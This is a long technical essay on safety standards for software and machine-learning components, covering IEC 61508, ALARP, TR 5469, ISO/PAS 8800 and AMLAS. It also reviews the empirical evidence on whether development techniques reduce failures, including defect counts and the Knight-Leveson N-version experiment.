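Johnson's *IEC 61508 Risk Classes* lists the standard's four classes of risk. Class I is intolerable and Class IV is negligible. A Class II risk is tolerable only if reducing it is impracticable or the costs would be "grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained", which is close to the test in *Edwards*. A Class III risk is tolerable if the cost of reducing it would exceed the improvement. That amounts to a disproportion factor of 1, whereas HSE's rule of thumb for low risks to the public is 2. A British company that applied Class III literally could therefore reject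 a measure that the law requires.

The owner of a chemical plant may use the ALARP test to decide that a shutdown function needs safety integrity level (SIL) 3. After that, cost has little effect on the choice of techniques. The developer must give a reason for omitting a highly recommended technique, but does not have to show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

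The finished record would show an inspector which techniques the developer used, why it left out others and who assessed the result. If the inspector accepts IEC 61508 as relevant good practice, this is useful evidence for the third of HSE's five steps, complying with good practice as far as it applies. But the record would not show whether a further measure was reasonably practicable. Suppose a SIL 4 version of the function would fail a tenth as often, removing 90 per cent of the remaining risk of explosion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner would have to pay up to about £84,000 for it. A complete SIL 3 record need not compare the cost of SIL 4 with this limit. It also need not consider a mechanical relief valve, which might be cheaper and would not depend on software.

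The owner cannot do this calculation for a single technique, such as formal proof, because the draft of the first edition only ranks techniques. It states that highly recommended techniques are more effective than recommended ones, other things being equal.

Littlewood and colleagues saw this problem before the first edition came out. They concluded that conformance to the standards of the time was not enough to confirm that a system was fit for purpose, and that the standards did not reflect ALARP. They wanted British representatives to negotiate changes to the emerging IEC standard. HSE is still cautious about relying on conformance alone. It attended meetings on the assessors' guide, but under a note in the guide, inspectors may still find such an assessment insufficient.

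### Aircraft, cars and military equipment

Civil aviation uses DO-178C, published in 2011, which sets objectives for developers to meet. One is to define software requirements that prevent hazards in the wider system. The software's level, from A for the most critical to E, depends mainly on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. More critical software must meet more objectives, with more independence in checking them.

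DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, had the same structure, and Habli and colleagues quote a passage from it that conflicts with IEC 61508. The passage states that developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use the level as a failure rate in their calculations. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) nonetheless compares the levels of several standards by approximate failure rate, with level A at 1 in a billion per hour and SIL 4 at 1 in 100 million per hour. Such a comparison is a fair guide to how much depends on the software, but it does not show that software developed to level A fails a tenth as often as software developed to SIL 4.

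ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, is closer to IEC 61508. Its tables grade methods for four automotive levels, from A to D. The level depends partly on whether the driver could still control the car after a failure. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the standard's table on handling errors. There, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at levels C and D. It recommends running independent copies of a function in parallel at level C and highly recommends it at level D.

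The UK Ministry of Defence moved further from the fixed list. Its earlier standards had prescribed methods, but Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4, from 2007, required contractors to produce a safety case and let them choose the methods. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The ministry commissioned guidance on doing this for software, which Menon, Hawkins and colleagues describe in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*. The developer must argue that the safety requirements are complete and accurate, that the software satisfies them, that each one can be traced from the hazard down to the code, and that the software and its development process were good enough for people to trust the evidence. The developer should also search for evidence against the argument.

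The guidance calls a lack of evidence an "assurance deficit". A developer may leave one in place if the cost of removing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. This is much closer to ALARP than anything in the technique tables. Under this approach, a developer who decided against 6,000 simulated demands would have to explain what uncertainty remained and why removing it was not worth the money. But the freedom caused problems. Menon and colleagues report that many projects lacked clear guidance on how to judge software under the new standard. On the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, for example, the project team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe.

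### The "4+1" principles

These standards differ in form but have much in common. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, reduce the common core to four principles and one more that applies to all of them. They illustrate the four with failures in which someone neglected the principle:

1. **Define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards.** Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, interpreted one keystroke as several. A nurse who entered a rate of 10 millilitres an hour could get 100.
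2. **Preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down into detail.** An Airbus A320 should open its spoilers, the panels on the wings that help it slow down, only on the ground. Put simply, the software checked whether each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. In Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed tilted to one side on a very wet runway, and neither condition was true at first. The software followed its detailed requirements, the plane did not slow down in time, and two people died.
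3. **Show that the software satisfies its requirements.** A software error that shut down the engines too early probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Inadequate testing had contributed.
4. **Identify and deal with hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not anticipate.** On a Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005, one accelerometer had failed four years earlier and the software was ignoring it. But the software lost track of this fault whenever it restarted. When the backup accelerometer failed too, it went back to the broken one, and the pilot had to override the autopilot.

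The "+1" principle is that confidence in meeting the other four should match the software's contribution to the risk. The main flight computer of the Boeing 777 has no backup that could save the aircraft, so its developers had to produce extensive evidence, including mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor, so the computerised system contributes less to the risk and its developers needed less evidence.

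Hawkins and colleagues compare DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 with these principles. All three deal well with checking software against its requirements. They are weaker on whether the detailed requirements preserve the original intent, which was the problem in Warsaw. They are weakest on analysing the software itself for hazardous behaviour, because they mostly leave hazard analysis to the designers of the whole system. The third edition of IEC 61508 should help a little. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the new software part, the new edition moves an analysis of software failures from the final assessment to the design of the architecture, when changes are easier to make.

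### A good process and a safe product

In *Software safety*, Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between the failure rate a function needs and the process evidence developers offer. A careful process is a reason to trust its outputs, such as test results and proofs. Developers need a further argument to show that those outputs are the right evidence for the function. The record for the shutdown function might contain a performance test that satisfied every criterion, but the plant's owner needs to know whether the valve will close in time whenever the pressure passes the limit, even if the program is also handling a broken sensor. Habli and colleagues want developers to start from such claims about the product and choose evidence that supports them.

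The IEC committee's draft of the first edition warns that selecting techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required level of safety. It tells assessors to consider whether the developers fully understand their methods and whether the methods suit the problem. But Bishop complains that people abuse the standard by treating compliance with the techniques as proof of the failure rate. He finds no technical basis for that link. Evidence is also needed to establish whether the techniques lower failure rates at all.

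Bishop shows how demanding the claim is with a formula for the worst case. If testers run software under realistic and unchanging conditions for T hours, and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, then

failure rate ≤ N / (e × T)

where N is the number of dangerous faults at the start and e is about 2.718. After 10,000 hours of testing, a function in continuous use could be sure of meeting SIL 3 only if N were no more than 0.0027. Since software cannot contain a fraction of a fault, Bishop interprets this as a 99.7 per cent probability that it contains no dangerous fault at all. That is much harder to achieve in a large program than in a small one. Good commercial developers might leave 3 faults in every 1,000 lines of code, so the same process could produce 3 faults in a short program and 3,000 in a program of a million lines. The technique tables make no allowance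 for this.

The best defence of prescribed processes is that they make systems comparable. The 61508 Association wrote its guide to give assessors a shared interpretation of the standard that doesn't depend on personal preference. A company buying a pressure sensor can ask two suppliers for the same kinds of evidence and see which is missing something. Safety cases can make comparison harder. Littlewood and colleagues found that a case from one British industry might not be acceptable in another, and they identified ALARP for software as one of the problem areas.

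This is a good reason to keep the tables, but two products developed to SIL 3 are comparable in the methods their developers used, and one could still fail far more often than the other. A duty holder can get most of the benefits of both the tables and a separate safety argument by using the tables to decide what evidence to collect, then arguing from that evidence that the function is safe. At SIL 3 the argument should take only modest extra work, since the developer already has to produce most of the evidence.

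### Sixteen years between editions

The tables can also go out of date. IEC published the first edition of the software part in 1998 and the second on 30 April 2010, according to its catalogue. National committees received IEC's committee draft for vote (2025) of the third edition in February 2025. The final text was ready by June 2026, according to the listing by DPS, Albania's standards body, and the last vote closed on 13 November. Genorma still listed the edition as in development after that date, and IEC does not appear to have published it by early December. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the second edition, now more than 16 years old, remains in force.

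The new edition makes a fair number of changes to the software part, including stricter rules for software tools and new requirements for retesting after a modification. The 2025 draft keeps the technique tables as a mandatory annex. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists only two significant changes to the catalogue that describes the techniques: a revised annex on equipment with a record of successful use and the transfer of two other annexes to a different part. For the part that contains the ALARP annex, Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3* lists only updated references and alignment with the rest of the series.

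*IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), a University of Edinburgh lecture, notes that most of the design techniques in the catalogue date from the twentieth century, and that newer versions or other methods have replaced all the formal methods listed there. The lecture gives the wrong date for the last revision, but the 1997 draft supports the point about age, since it names formal methods such as VDM and Z. Old techniques can still be good, and shutdown functions that close a valve have changed little since 1997.

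The longer interval matters more where the technology or the cost of a measure changes quickly. IEC's introduction describes the framework as robust enough for future developments in a rapidly developing technology. That may be true of the steps from hazard to SIL, but the technique grades reflect what the committee knew when it wrote them. For example, if formal proof became cheap enough to use on every shutdown function, an owner might have to adopt it at SIL 3 to meet the ALARP test, even if the table still graded it only R. Under the draft of the third edition, the new text would stay unchanged until 2028.

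## How the standards treat functions learned from data

IEC 61508 assumes that engineers specify what the software must do, programmers write it, and testers compare the result with the specification. For a learned component, developers instead collect examples, and a training program adjusts the component's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. Standards committees have had to decide how much of the old method still works for learned components.

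The standards bodies' first general guidance on functions learned from data was ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on using AI in and around safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with TR 5469 or breach it. But Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that courts still use such documents as a guide to what the profession considers the state of its practice.

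### What training breaks

The specification for the chemical plant's shutdown function might be a single sentence: close the feed valve when the pressure passes the limit. A tester can work out from this what the program should do at any pressure. The warehouse truck's pedestrian detector has only labelled pictures instead of such a specification. TR 5469 cites detecting every pedestrian as an example of a requirement that is hard to specify, because someone would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. If none of the pictures shows a wheelchair user, the detector may never learn to recognise one, and an assessor has no written requirement that would reveal the gap.

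Developers also cannot check the safety measures in a learned component one at a time. In ordinary safety software, each hazard has its own countermeasures, which engineers usually design not to interfere with each other. In a learned component, pictures added to deal with one hazard can change how it handles all the others. Suppose the detector misses 40 in every 1,000 people in yellow jackets and 10 in every 1,000 other people. The developer adds pictures of yellow jackets and retrains it, and it then misses 5 in every 1,000 people in yellow jackets and 15 in every 1,000 others. If one person in 20 wears yellow, the overall rate rises from 11.5 to 14.5 misses per 1,000 people, so the yard is more dangerous even though the measure reduced the hazard it was meant for.

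Some familiar software tests are much less informative for functions learned from data. Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of a program's branches that their tests have run, since an untested branch may contain a mistake. TR 5469 notes that deep neural networks, the layered networks behind most image recognition, typically have no branching statements. Processing a single picture can therefore run nearly all of the network's code, so a perfect coverage score is almost no evidence that the network will handle the next picture correctly.

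Retraining changes the component that the testers verified, but the old results can also become invalid without retraining. TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data, for instance because the seasons change or someone replaces a camera. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if the company raises the trucks' top speed, a person 3 metres away may now be too close, although the picture looks the same.

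### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 gives an example scheme for sorting AI components by how they are used and how well engineers can assure them. The usage levels are as follows, with examples from the warehouse.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | The detector triggers the emergency stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | AI looks for faults in the braking circuit |
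| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | AI generates the program for the emergency stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | AI helps develop a display of brake wear |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI plans routes, which changes how often a truck meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | AI counts stock on an isolated computer |

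The other axis has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review a class I component using existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

The class depends on the component, not on whether it is called AI. If training produces a simple formula with three coefficients, an engineer may be able to check each one against the physics of the plant and treat the formula as class I. A neural network usually has too many parameters to check this way. One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a network may be class I, while the trained network is class II or III.

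According to its introduction, TR 5469 gives a qualitative overview of the relative risk of each combination, but the published table contains no risk scores. It sorts the combinations by what the developer can do about them:

- **Class I at any level, and any class at level D:** apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards.
- **Class II at levels A1 to C:** apply those concepts together with further requirements chosen for the case.
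- **Class III at levels A1 to C:** no suitable set of methods was known at the time of publication.

Broadly, the concern grows from class I to class III and from level D to level A1. The table does not show whether a class II component at level A1 is riskier than a class III component at level C, or by how much, so the scheme cannot provide the value of R for an ALARP calculation.

Even a level C use of AI can raise the risk substantially. In the chemical plant, the pressure runs out of control about once in 50 years and the shutdown function fails once in 2,000 demands. If the owner installs an AI process controller that saves energy but lets the pressure run out of control once in 5 years, the yearly probability of an explosion becomes 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. This is ten times the owner's target, although the shutdown function is unchanged. To get back to the target, the shutdown function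 would have to fail no more than once in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4 instead of SIL 3.

Level D can therefore be attractive to designers. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen spreads, to help operators understand the situation better. Because an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function, the designers place the AI at level D, which is also the only level where the scheme permits a model to keep learning in operation. The classification seems right for the shutdown system itself, but it depends on how operators use the predictions. If a reassuring forecast leads them to delay closing a valve, the AI changes how often the plant needs the shutdown system, which puts the AI at level C.

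The warehouse company could similarly fit each truck with a conventional laser scanner that stops it when anything comes too close, and use the learned detector only to slow the truck earlier. The detector would then be at level C. TR 5469 also considers a human supervisor, but warns that people sometimes add risk. Its example is a driver who takes over from a cautious autonomous car without realising there is black ice on the road.

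### The three-stage realisation principle

For components that existing standards cannot fully cover, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise (which includes training), and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage the developer goes through the same steps:

1. Choose the properties the component should have, such as robustness to small changes in the picture.
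2. Break each property into topics that someone can investigate.
3. Find methods and techniques for each topic.
4. Set acceptance criteria, such as a limit on the component's estimated uncertainty.

An overall argument must then show that these criteria fit a general standard of acceptable risk. TR 5469 names ALARP and others, such as GAMAB, the French rule that a new system should be at least as good overall as what already exists. The clause gives no method for showing this.

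A worked example in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition closely resembles the warehouse truck. A mobile robot carries materials around an industrial warehouse, and a neural network turns its camera images into a map of distances. Conventional software checks the map and stops the robot if something is too close. The network is at level A1. The example puts it in class II because available methods could be identified for each desired property.

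That reasoning leaves much to the developer's judgement. A component is class II rather than class III if the extra methods are good enough, but the example shows only that such methods exist. For instance, to decide when testing is complete, the developer should consider the amount and type of test data and set "predetermined stopping criteria". The example doesn't specify how many pictures are enough, whether 1,000 or 10 million. A developer who chooses weak criteria can therefore describe a component as class II when a more sceptical engineer would call it class III.

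The choice of measurement is just as open. The example lists measures for the pixel, the single image, the sequence of images and the whole data set. Suppose two networks each miss a person in 1 per cent of single images, and each takes five images before the robot has to brake. If the first network's misses are independent, its chance of missing the person in all five is 1 in 10 billion. But if the second network never recognises people who are crouching, and they appear in 1 per cent of images, its chance is 1 in 100.

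TR 5469 therefore mainly describes a process, with a catalogue of methods to choose from. It leaves the developer to justify the properties, methods and thresholds, and the claim that together they reduce the risk enough.

### Which of the old techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 comments on how each technique in the tables of IEC 61508's software part applies to AI. Some of its comments follow.

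| Technique | Use with AI components |
|---|---|
| Black-box and performance testing | Carry over |
| Probabilistic testing | Carries over, but testers must define a target probability and specify the test set systematically |
| Fault detection | Should include checks for inputs unlike the training data and for new kinds of object |
| Graceful degradation | Can take effect when the component becomes less certain of its output |
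| Independent copies of a function | Should differ in their training data as well as their software |
| Limits on module size | Count parameters, nodes or layers instead of lines of code |
| Language subset | Works for supporting libraries, very difficult for the trained model |
| Static analysis | Works for supporting libraries, can be harder for the trained model |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions, hardly possible for the whole application |
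| Stateless design | Not appropriate |
| Artificial intelligence for correcting faults | Under review for future editions of IEC 61508 |

Stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory of earlier inputs, is the only technique that Annex A rates "not appropriate" without qualification. The annex gives no reason, and the rating is odd because many image detectors process each picture separately. The entry on formal proof has larger consequences because IEC 61508 highly recommends the technique at SIL 4. A developer who wanted a SIL 4 neural network would first have to explain why formal proof was missing.

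Unlike the original tables, Annex A recommends that developers plan changes to a model during development, because they already expect to make them. The plan should include a protocol that states which events trigger a change and what to do when they occur. An owner could use such a protocol to decide in advance which tests to repeat after each retraining.

Annex A is less useful for learned components than its length suggests. It formally covers only class I elements. In a pedestrian detector, these are mostly the libraries and other software that run the network, not the parameters, which contain what the detector has learned about people. A developer could fill in many rows of the table with excellent evidence about the libraries and still know little about whether the truck will stop. A technique that "carries over" may also find fewer faults in a neural network than in ordinary code,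 and Annex A reports no measurements of this.

Annex C comes closer to a technique table for the learned part. It takes most of its content from a single earlier source and grades measures for low, middle and high requirements. To make a model robust, it suggests standard training precautions such as cross-validation at the low level. It adds training on inputs designed to cause errors at the middle level, and calculating how far an input can change before the output might become wrong at the high level.

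For data, the middle level includes pairwise coverage of the most relevant risk factors. Suppose the warehouse company describes its pictures by lighting, clothing, posture, distance and floor surface, with four options for each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen pictures can include every pair of options at least once. Any three of these factors have 64 combinations, and 16 pictures can contain at most a quarter of them. A data set could therefore meet the pairwise criterion without showing a person crouching in dim light on a wet floor, even if that is the only situation in which the detector fails. At the high level, developers set stricter standards, such as coverage of every three factors together, according to the severity of the risk.

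### New and mature technology

TR 5469 has a short clause on the maturity of the technology. New technologies bring risks that are unknown or hard to assess. Engineers usually have more experience with mature technologies and can identify and deal with the risks more easily. But people can become less alert to the risks of a technology they know well. The benefits of maturity therefore depend on continuous monitoring, for example with data from the field, and on training and maintenance.

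This is sensible advice, but the clause contains no scale of maturity and no test for when a technology has become mature, so a developer cannot use it to show that a five-year-old type of network is safer than a new one. The clause also treats maturity as specific to an application, so years of success in sorting photographs would count for little in a warehouse.

A component's technology class can also change over time. A component is in class III because engineers lack adequate methods for it, so a new method could move it to class II even if the component stays the same. A duty holder who rejected such a component in 2024, or confined it to level D, might have grounds to reconsider in 2027. Anyone who relies on the classification should record its date and the methods it was based on.

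### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469's description of AI does not fit one of AI's early safety-critical uses. In the passages he quotes, a model contains knowledge about some subject, and an algorithm, which is ordinary software, uses that knowledge. For example, a truck's control program might query the detector to check whether anyone is ahead. Ladkin calls such a model an oracle.

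Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address adaptive control, which has been used to fly an aircraft. In 1989 the crew of a DC-10 lost the use of all its control surfaces and had to steer by varying engine thrust. NASA later fitted an MD-11 with a neural network that translated the pilot's normal commands into engine thrust and continued to learn during the flight. In Ladkin's analysis, an adaptive controller of this kind does not query a model, and it outputs commands instead of predictions. It also contains the neural network itself, so the suggestion that existing standards can often handle the algorithm is implausible here.

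The published text weakens part of this objection. Ladkin quotes a description of AI as "an algorithm and a model", apparently from an earlier draft. The published text instead describes AI as a model and its parameters, and places the application's knowledge in the parameters. This description fits a neural network that flies an aircraft reasonably well. Ladkin also criticised the definitions for omitting "AI model", but the published text defines it.

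His conclusion still holds for controllers that learn while operating. TR 5469 allows that kind of learning only at level D, and a network that flies the aircraft cannot be at level D. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also states that its diagram of the three stages omits the feedback loops of systems that change the situation around them. Such feedback matters even for a controller that has stopped learning. If a network steers a truck slightly too far left, the next picture shows a view that correct steering would not have produced, and this can lead to further errors that tests on stored pictures would miss.

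The objection hardly applies to the pedestrian detector, which does answer queries from another program. Ladkin suggests assessing both kinds of system by their accuracy. A controller should be accurate for all inputs in its operating range, while an oracle needs to be accurate on the queries it receives from the rest of the system. This is clearer than a long list of desirable properties, but Ladkin leaves open how to turn accuracy into an estimate of risk, which he calls "the big question".

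### The third edition of IEC 61508

The forthcoming edition of IEC 61508 will make the technology classes part of a standard that sets requirements. Under the 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope clause does not extend the standard to class III software, although a note allows engineers to apply the concept of a SIL to the hardware that runs it. The drafted scope of the software part mentions class III in an incomplete sentence, so IEC may change the wording in the final text.

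Buyers should be careful with the note on hardware, because a supplier could truthfully offer a computer developed to SIL 3 that runs a class III pedestrian detector. The SIL would concern failures of the computer and would not indicate how often the detector misses someone.

The new edition adds few rules of its own for learned components. IEC has added definitions of the technology classes to Part 4, but the draft software part's only requirements on AI are references to external guidance, according to its foreword (IEC). The list of measures for class II will therefore be in TS 22440.

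TS 22440 is a technical specification in several parts, and unlike TR 5469 it will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, Part 1 will set requirements on matters such as risk factors, processes, techniques and architectures, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as covering all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Part 3, listed in the catalogue as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and no part appears to have been published by early December 2026.

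If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will depend on requirements for class II components that have not yet been published. Until they are, a developer can use TR 5469 as guidance but cannot claim to have met the complete list. For a class III component, there is no list to follow. In either case, a British duty holder would have to rely more on the later steps of HSE's procedure, looking for other measures and judging whether they are reasonably practicable.

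Together, IEC 61508 and TS 22440 will combine a process with lists of requirements and techniques. According to a note in the draft of Part 1, a developer can use a safety case to demonstrate conformity. In that safety case, the developer would argue only that it has met the standard's requirements, but an ALARP case needs more than that.

### Two other designs: ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS

For the car industry, ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends its existing vehicle safety standards to AI. A publicly available specification (PAS) is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard, and ISO has to convert or withdraw it within six years. Unlike TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 contains requirements for conformity. The contents list of ISO's draft shows that it closely follows ISO 26262, with clauses on applying that standard to AI and on how the AI work interacts with safety activities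 for the larger system.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, chooses measures for its design and data, tests it, monitors it in use, and assembles the evidence into an argument that it is safe enough. For a pedestrian detector in a car, the developer still has to justify how many missed pedestrians the vehicle can tolerate and why the chosen data represent the roads. Starting from the vehicle's requirements is an advantage because the braking system and other sensors affect how dangerous a miss is.

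AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, puts the argument first. Hawkins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021 as guidance that anyone can use, and it is not tied to one industry. It divides the work into six stages. Each stage has a set of activities and an argument pattern, which is a template of linked claims that the developer completes with evidence. For the warehouse detector, the developer would:

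1. **Set the scope.** Describe the yard, the detector's role in the truck and the safety requirements assigned to it.
2. **Define requirements for the learned component.** If a truck needs 4 metres to stop, the detector must recognise people from farther away than that, and the developer must say how reliably and in what conditions.
3. **Manage the data.** Argue that the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
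4. **Train the model.** Justify the type of model and the training method, and show that the result meets the requirements on internal test data.
5. **Verify the model.** Test it on separate data that the developers did not use.
6. **Deploy it.** Show that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the truck, and deal with conditions that differ from those assumed.

AMLAS prescribes the stages and the form of the argument but hardly any specific techniques. A developer can therefore adopt a better training method without waiting for a committee, provided that the evidence supports the same claims. This flexibility makes the assessor's job harder, because the assessor must judge, for example, whether 50,000 pictures are "complete" enough for this yard. A developer could also fill in every template with weak evidence and produce a case that looks finished.

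The patterns make some omissions easier to find than TR 5469 does. Because each claim about the data refers to a stated requirement, an assessor can ask which pictures support the claim that the detector recognises wheelchair users, and the developer must produce them or admit the gap. For an ALARP case, this is more useful than a record that the team applied a recommended technique.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the learned component from an analysis of the larger system, so the warehouse company could complete all six stages and still not know whether it also needs the fence. That question belongs in the safety case for the whole yard.

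## What evidence shows that the measures work

The owner of the chemical plant and the warehouse company both still need a value for R, the risk that a measure removes, and the standards rarely supply one. Some of the missing numbers come from experiments, counts of mistakes in finished programs and accident records. Each kind of evidence supports a different part of the comparison:

- **Controlled experiments** compare results with and without a measure under the same conditions. They can give the percentage of failures that the measure prevents, which is what R needs. Most of them use small programs and a single task.
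- **Defect counts** show how many mistakes remain in programs built in different ways. They can rank methods, but R also depends on how often each mistake leads to harm.
- **Service records** give the hours of use and the number of accidents. They can put an upper limit on a product's failure rate. They seldom isolate one measure, because nobody runs the same product without it.
- **Expert consensus** lies behind the grades in the technique tables. It may be reason enough to adopt a cheap measure, but opinion alone gives a weak estimate of R for an expensive one.

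Experts can produce a usable estimate of reliability when they have plenty of evidence. The computerised protection system at Sizewell B was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the experts weighed evidence from the development process, extensive testing and static analysis, and agreed that it supported a claim of only 1 in 1,000. Engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that this was enough. Littlewood adds that equally competent engineers made the wrong judgement about the Ariane 5 rocket.

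### Whether stricter levels reduce the risk

If the standards grade their measures correctly, software developed to a higher level should cause less harm. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, asked how much evidence there is that risk varies with the level, and questioned some of the assumptions behind the standards. McDermid concluded that there are "fundamental difficulties" with applying ALARP to software, which neither prescribing a process nor collecting evidence about the product can readily resolve.

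Other specialists have looked for the same evidence and found little. Littlewood calls it surprising that there is so little data on how reliably software from a given process performs in use. Even good data would give only an average, and the next project might do much better or worse. Bishop, in *Is ultra reliable software needed for safety*, finds "very little empirical evidence" for the failure rates linked to SIL 4. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) judged that software certification schemes had a mixed record, and that some were largely ineffective and some counterproductive.

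The most direct comparison between levels comes from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft whose software British analysts examined with static analysis in the 1990s. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the SPARK programming language, reports that the analysts found no statistically significant difference in errors between DO-178B Level A and Level B code. If that is right, the extra work for Level A achieved little.

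Much of that extra work goes into meeting a code-coverage criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the shutdown function should close the valve when the system is armed and either of two sensors reads high, but the programmer has written it so that both sensors must read high. A weaker criterion requires only that the decision be true in at least one test and false in another. Two tests with both sensors high, one with the system armed and one with it disarmed, would meet that criterion, and the faulty program would pass both. MC/DC also requires tests with only one sensor high, which the faulty program would fail by leaving the valve open.

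So the criterion can find mistakes that simpler tests miss, but the C-130J data may not show how many dangerous mistakes it finds in practice. In *Thorough Test Suite*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Chapman (2019) asked whether the systems behind the comparison had already been tested when the analysts examined them. Daniels (2019), who had led one of the teams of analysts, replied that most of the code had not yet gone through the DO-178B verification process. The analysts had also counted everything from potentially catastrophic faults to spelling mistakes in documents. The certification engineer rejected the worst program, which had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines, so the aircraft never used it.

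The brochure, by contrast, states that the analysis found safety-critical errors in Level A code after certification. If Daniels's account is correct, the comparison is weak evidence of whether verification to Level A works, because much of the code had not yet gone through it. Neither account can supply a value for R.

### Counting the mistakes that remain

Defect counts give clearer differences between methods. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, collected these:

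| Method or project | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Good practice, by agreement among four specialists in 2004 | Less than 1 |
| Les Hatton's "Safer C" procedures | 0.24 |
| Praxis, advice system for landing helicopters on ships (1997, 27,000 lines) | 0.22 |
| Praxis, security for the Mondex smart card (1999, 100,000 lines) | 0.04 |

The best result is about 25 times better than the limit for good practice. But the projects differed in size and purpose, and some may have been searched more thoroughly for remaining defects. Hatton counted only executable lines, while Praxis also counted comments, which makes its defect rates look lower.

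The C-130J analysis at least covered programs for a single aircraft. According to the brochure, code in SPARK had a tenth of the error rate of code in Ada, which had a tenth of the rate of code in C. Daniels accepts that ranking but points out that there was only one SPARK program. Its quality might have come from its programmers or from an easy task. Better comparisons are hard to find. Thomas (2021) remarked that there is "very little published data" on how many faults remain in delivered software.

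Even a perfect count of defects would not give R, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood reproduces figures from Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of problem reports on IBM software. In one product, about 34 per cent of the faults were so obscure that each would show itself only once in 5,000 years of use. At the other extreme, 0.7 per cent of the faults would each show themselves every 19 months. Multiplying each group's share of the faults by its failure rate gives its share of the failures:

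| Faults | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| The most obscure group | 34 per cent | Less than 1 per cent |
| The two most frequent groups | 2 per cent | About 66 per cent |

A method that removes a third of the faults might therefore prevent almost no failures or most of them, depending on which faults it removes. Ladkin confused the share of faults with the share of failures in concluding from the same data that faults too rare for testing to find cause a third of all failures.

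Rare faults in a shutdown function may still matter most. A fault that appears only when the pressure is rising quickly and a sensor has failed will cause very few failures, but they will happen when shutdown is most needed. An owner who wants to use defect counts in an ALARP case therefore needs to know how each kind of defect would affect the valve.

### Independently written versions

The best-known controlled experiment concerns redundancy. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct versions outvote the faulty one.

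*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports a test of this from the 1980s. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst failed about 1 per cent of the tests. The students were poor judges of their own work. The 21 who estimated their program's reliability gave a median of 95 per cent, although even the worst program passed about 99 per cent of the tests.

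If the versions fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same test is

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed, this comes to about 127 tests in the million, a figure given in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and in two tests eight versions failed together. The students had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when the computer rounds its numbers. Shared teaching does not explain this, since the common faults occurred at both universities.

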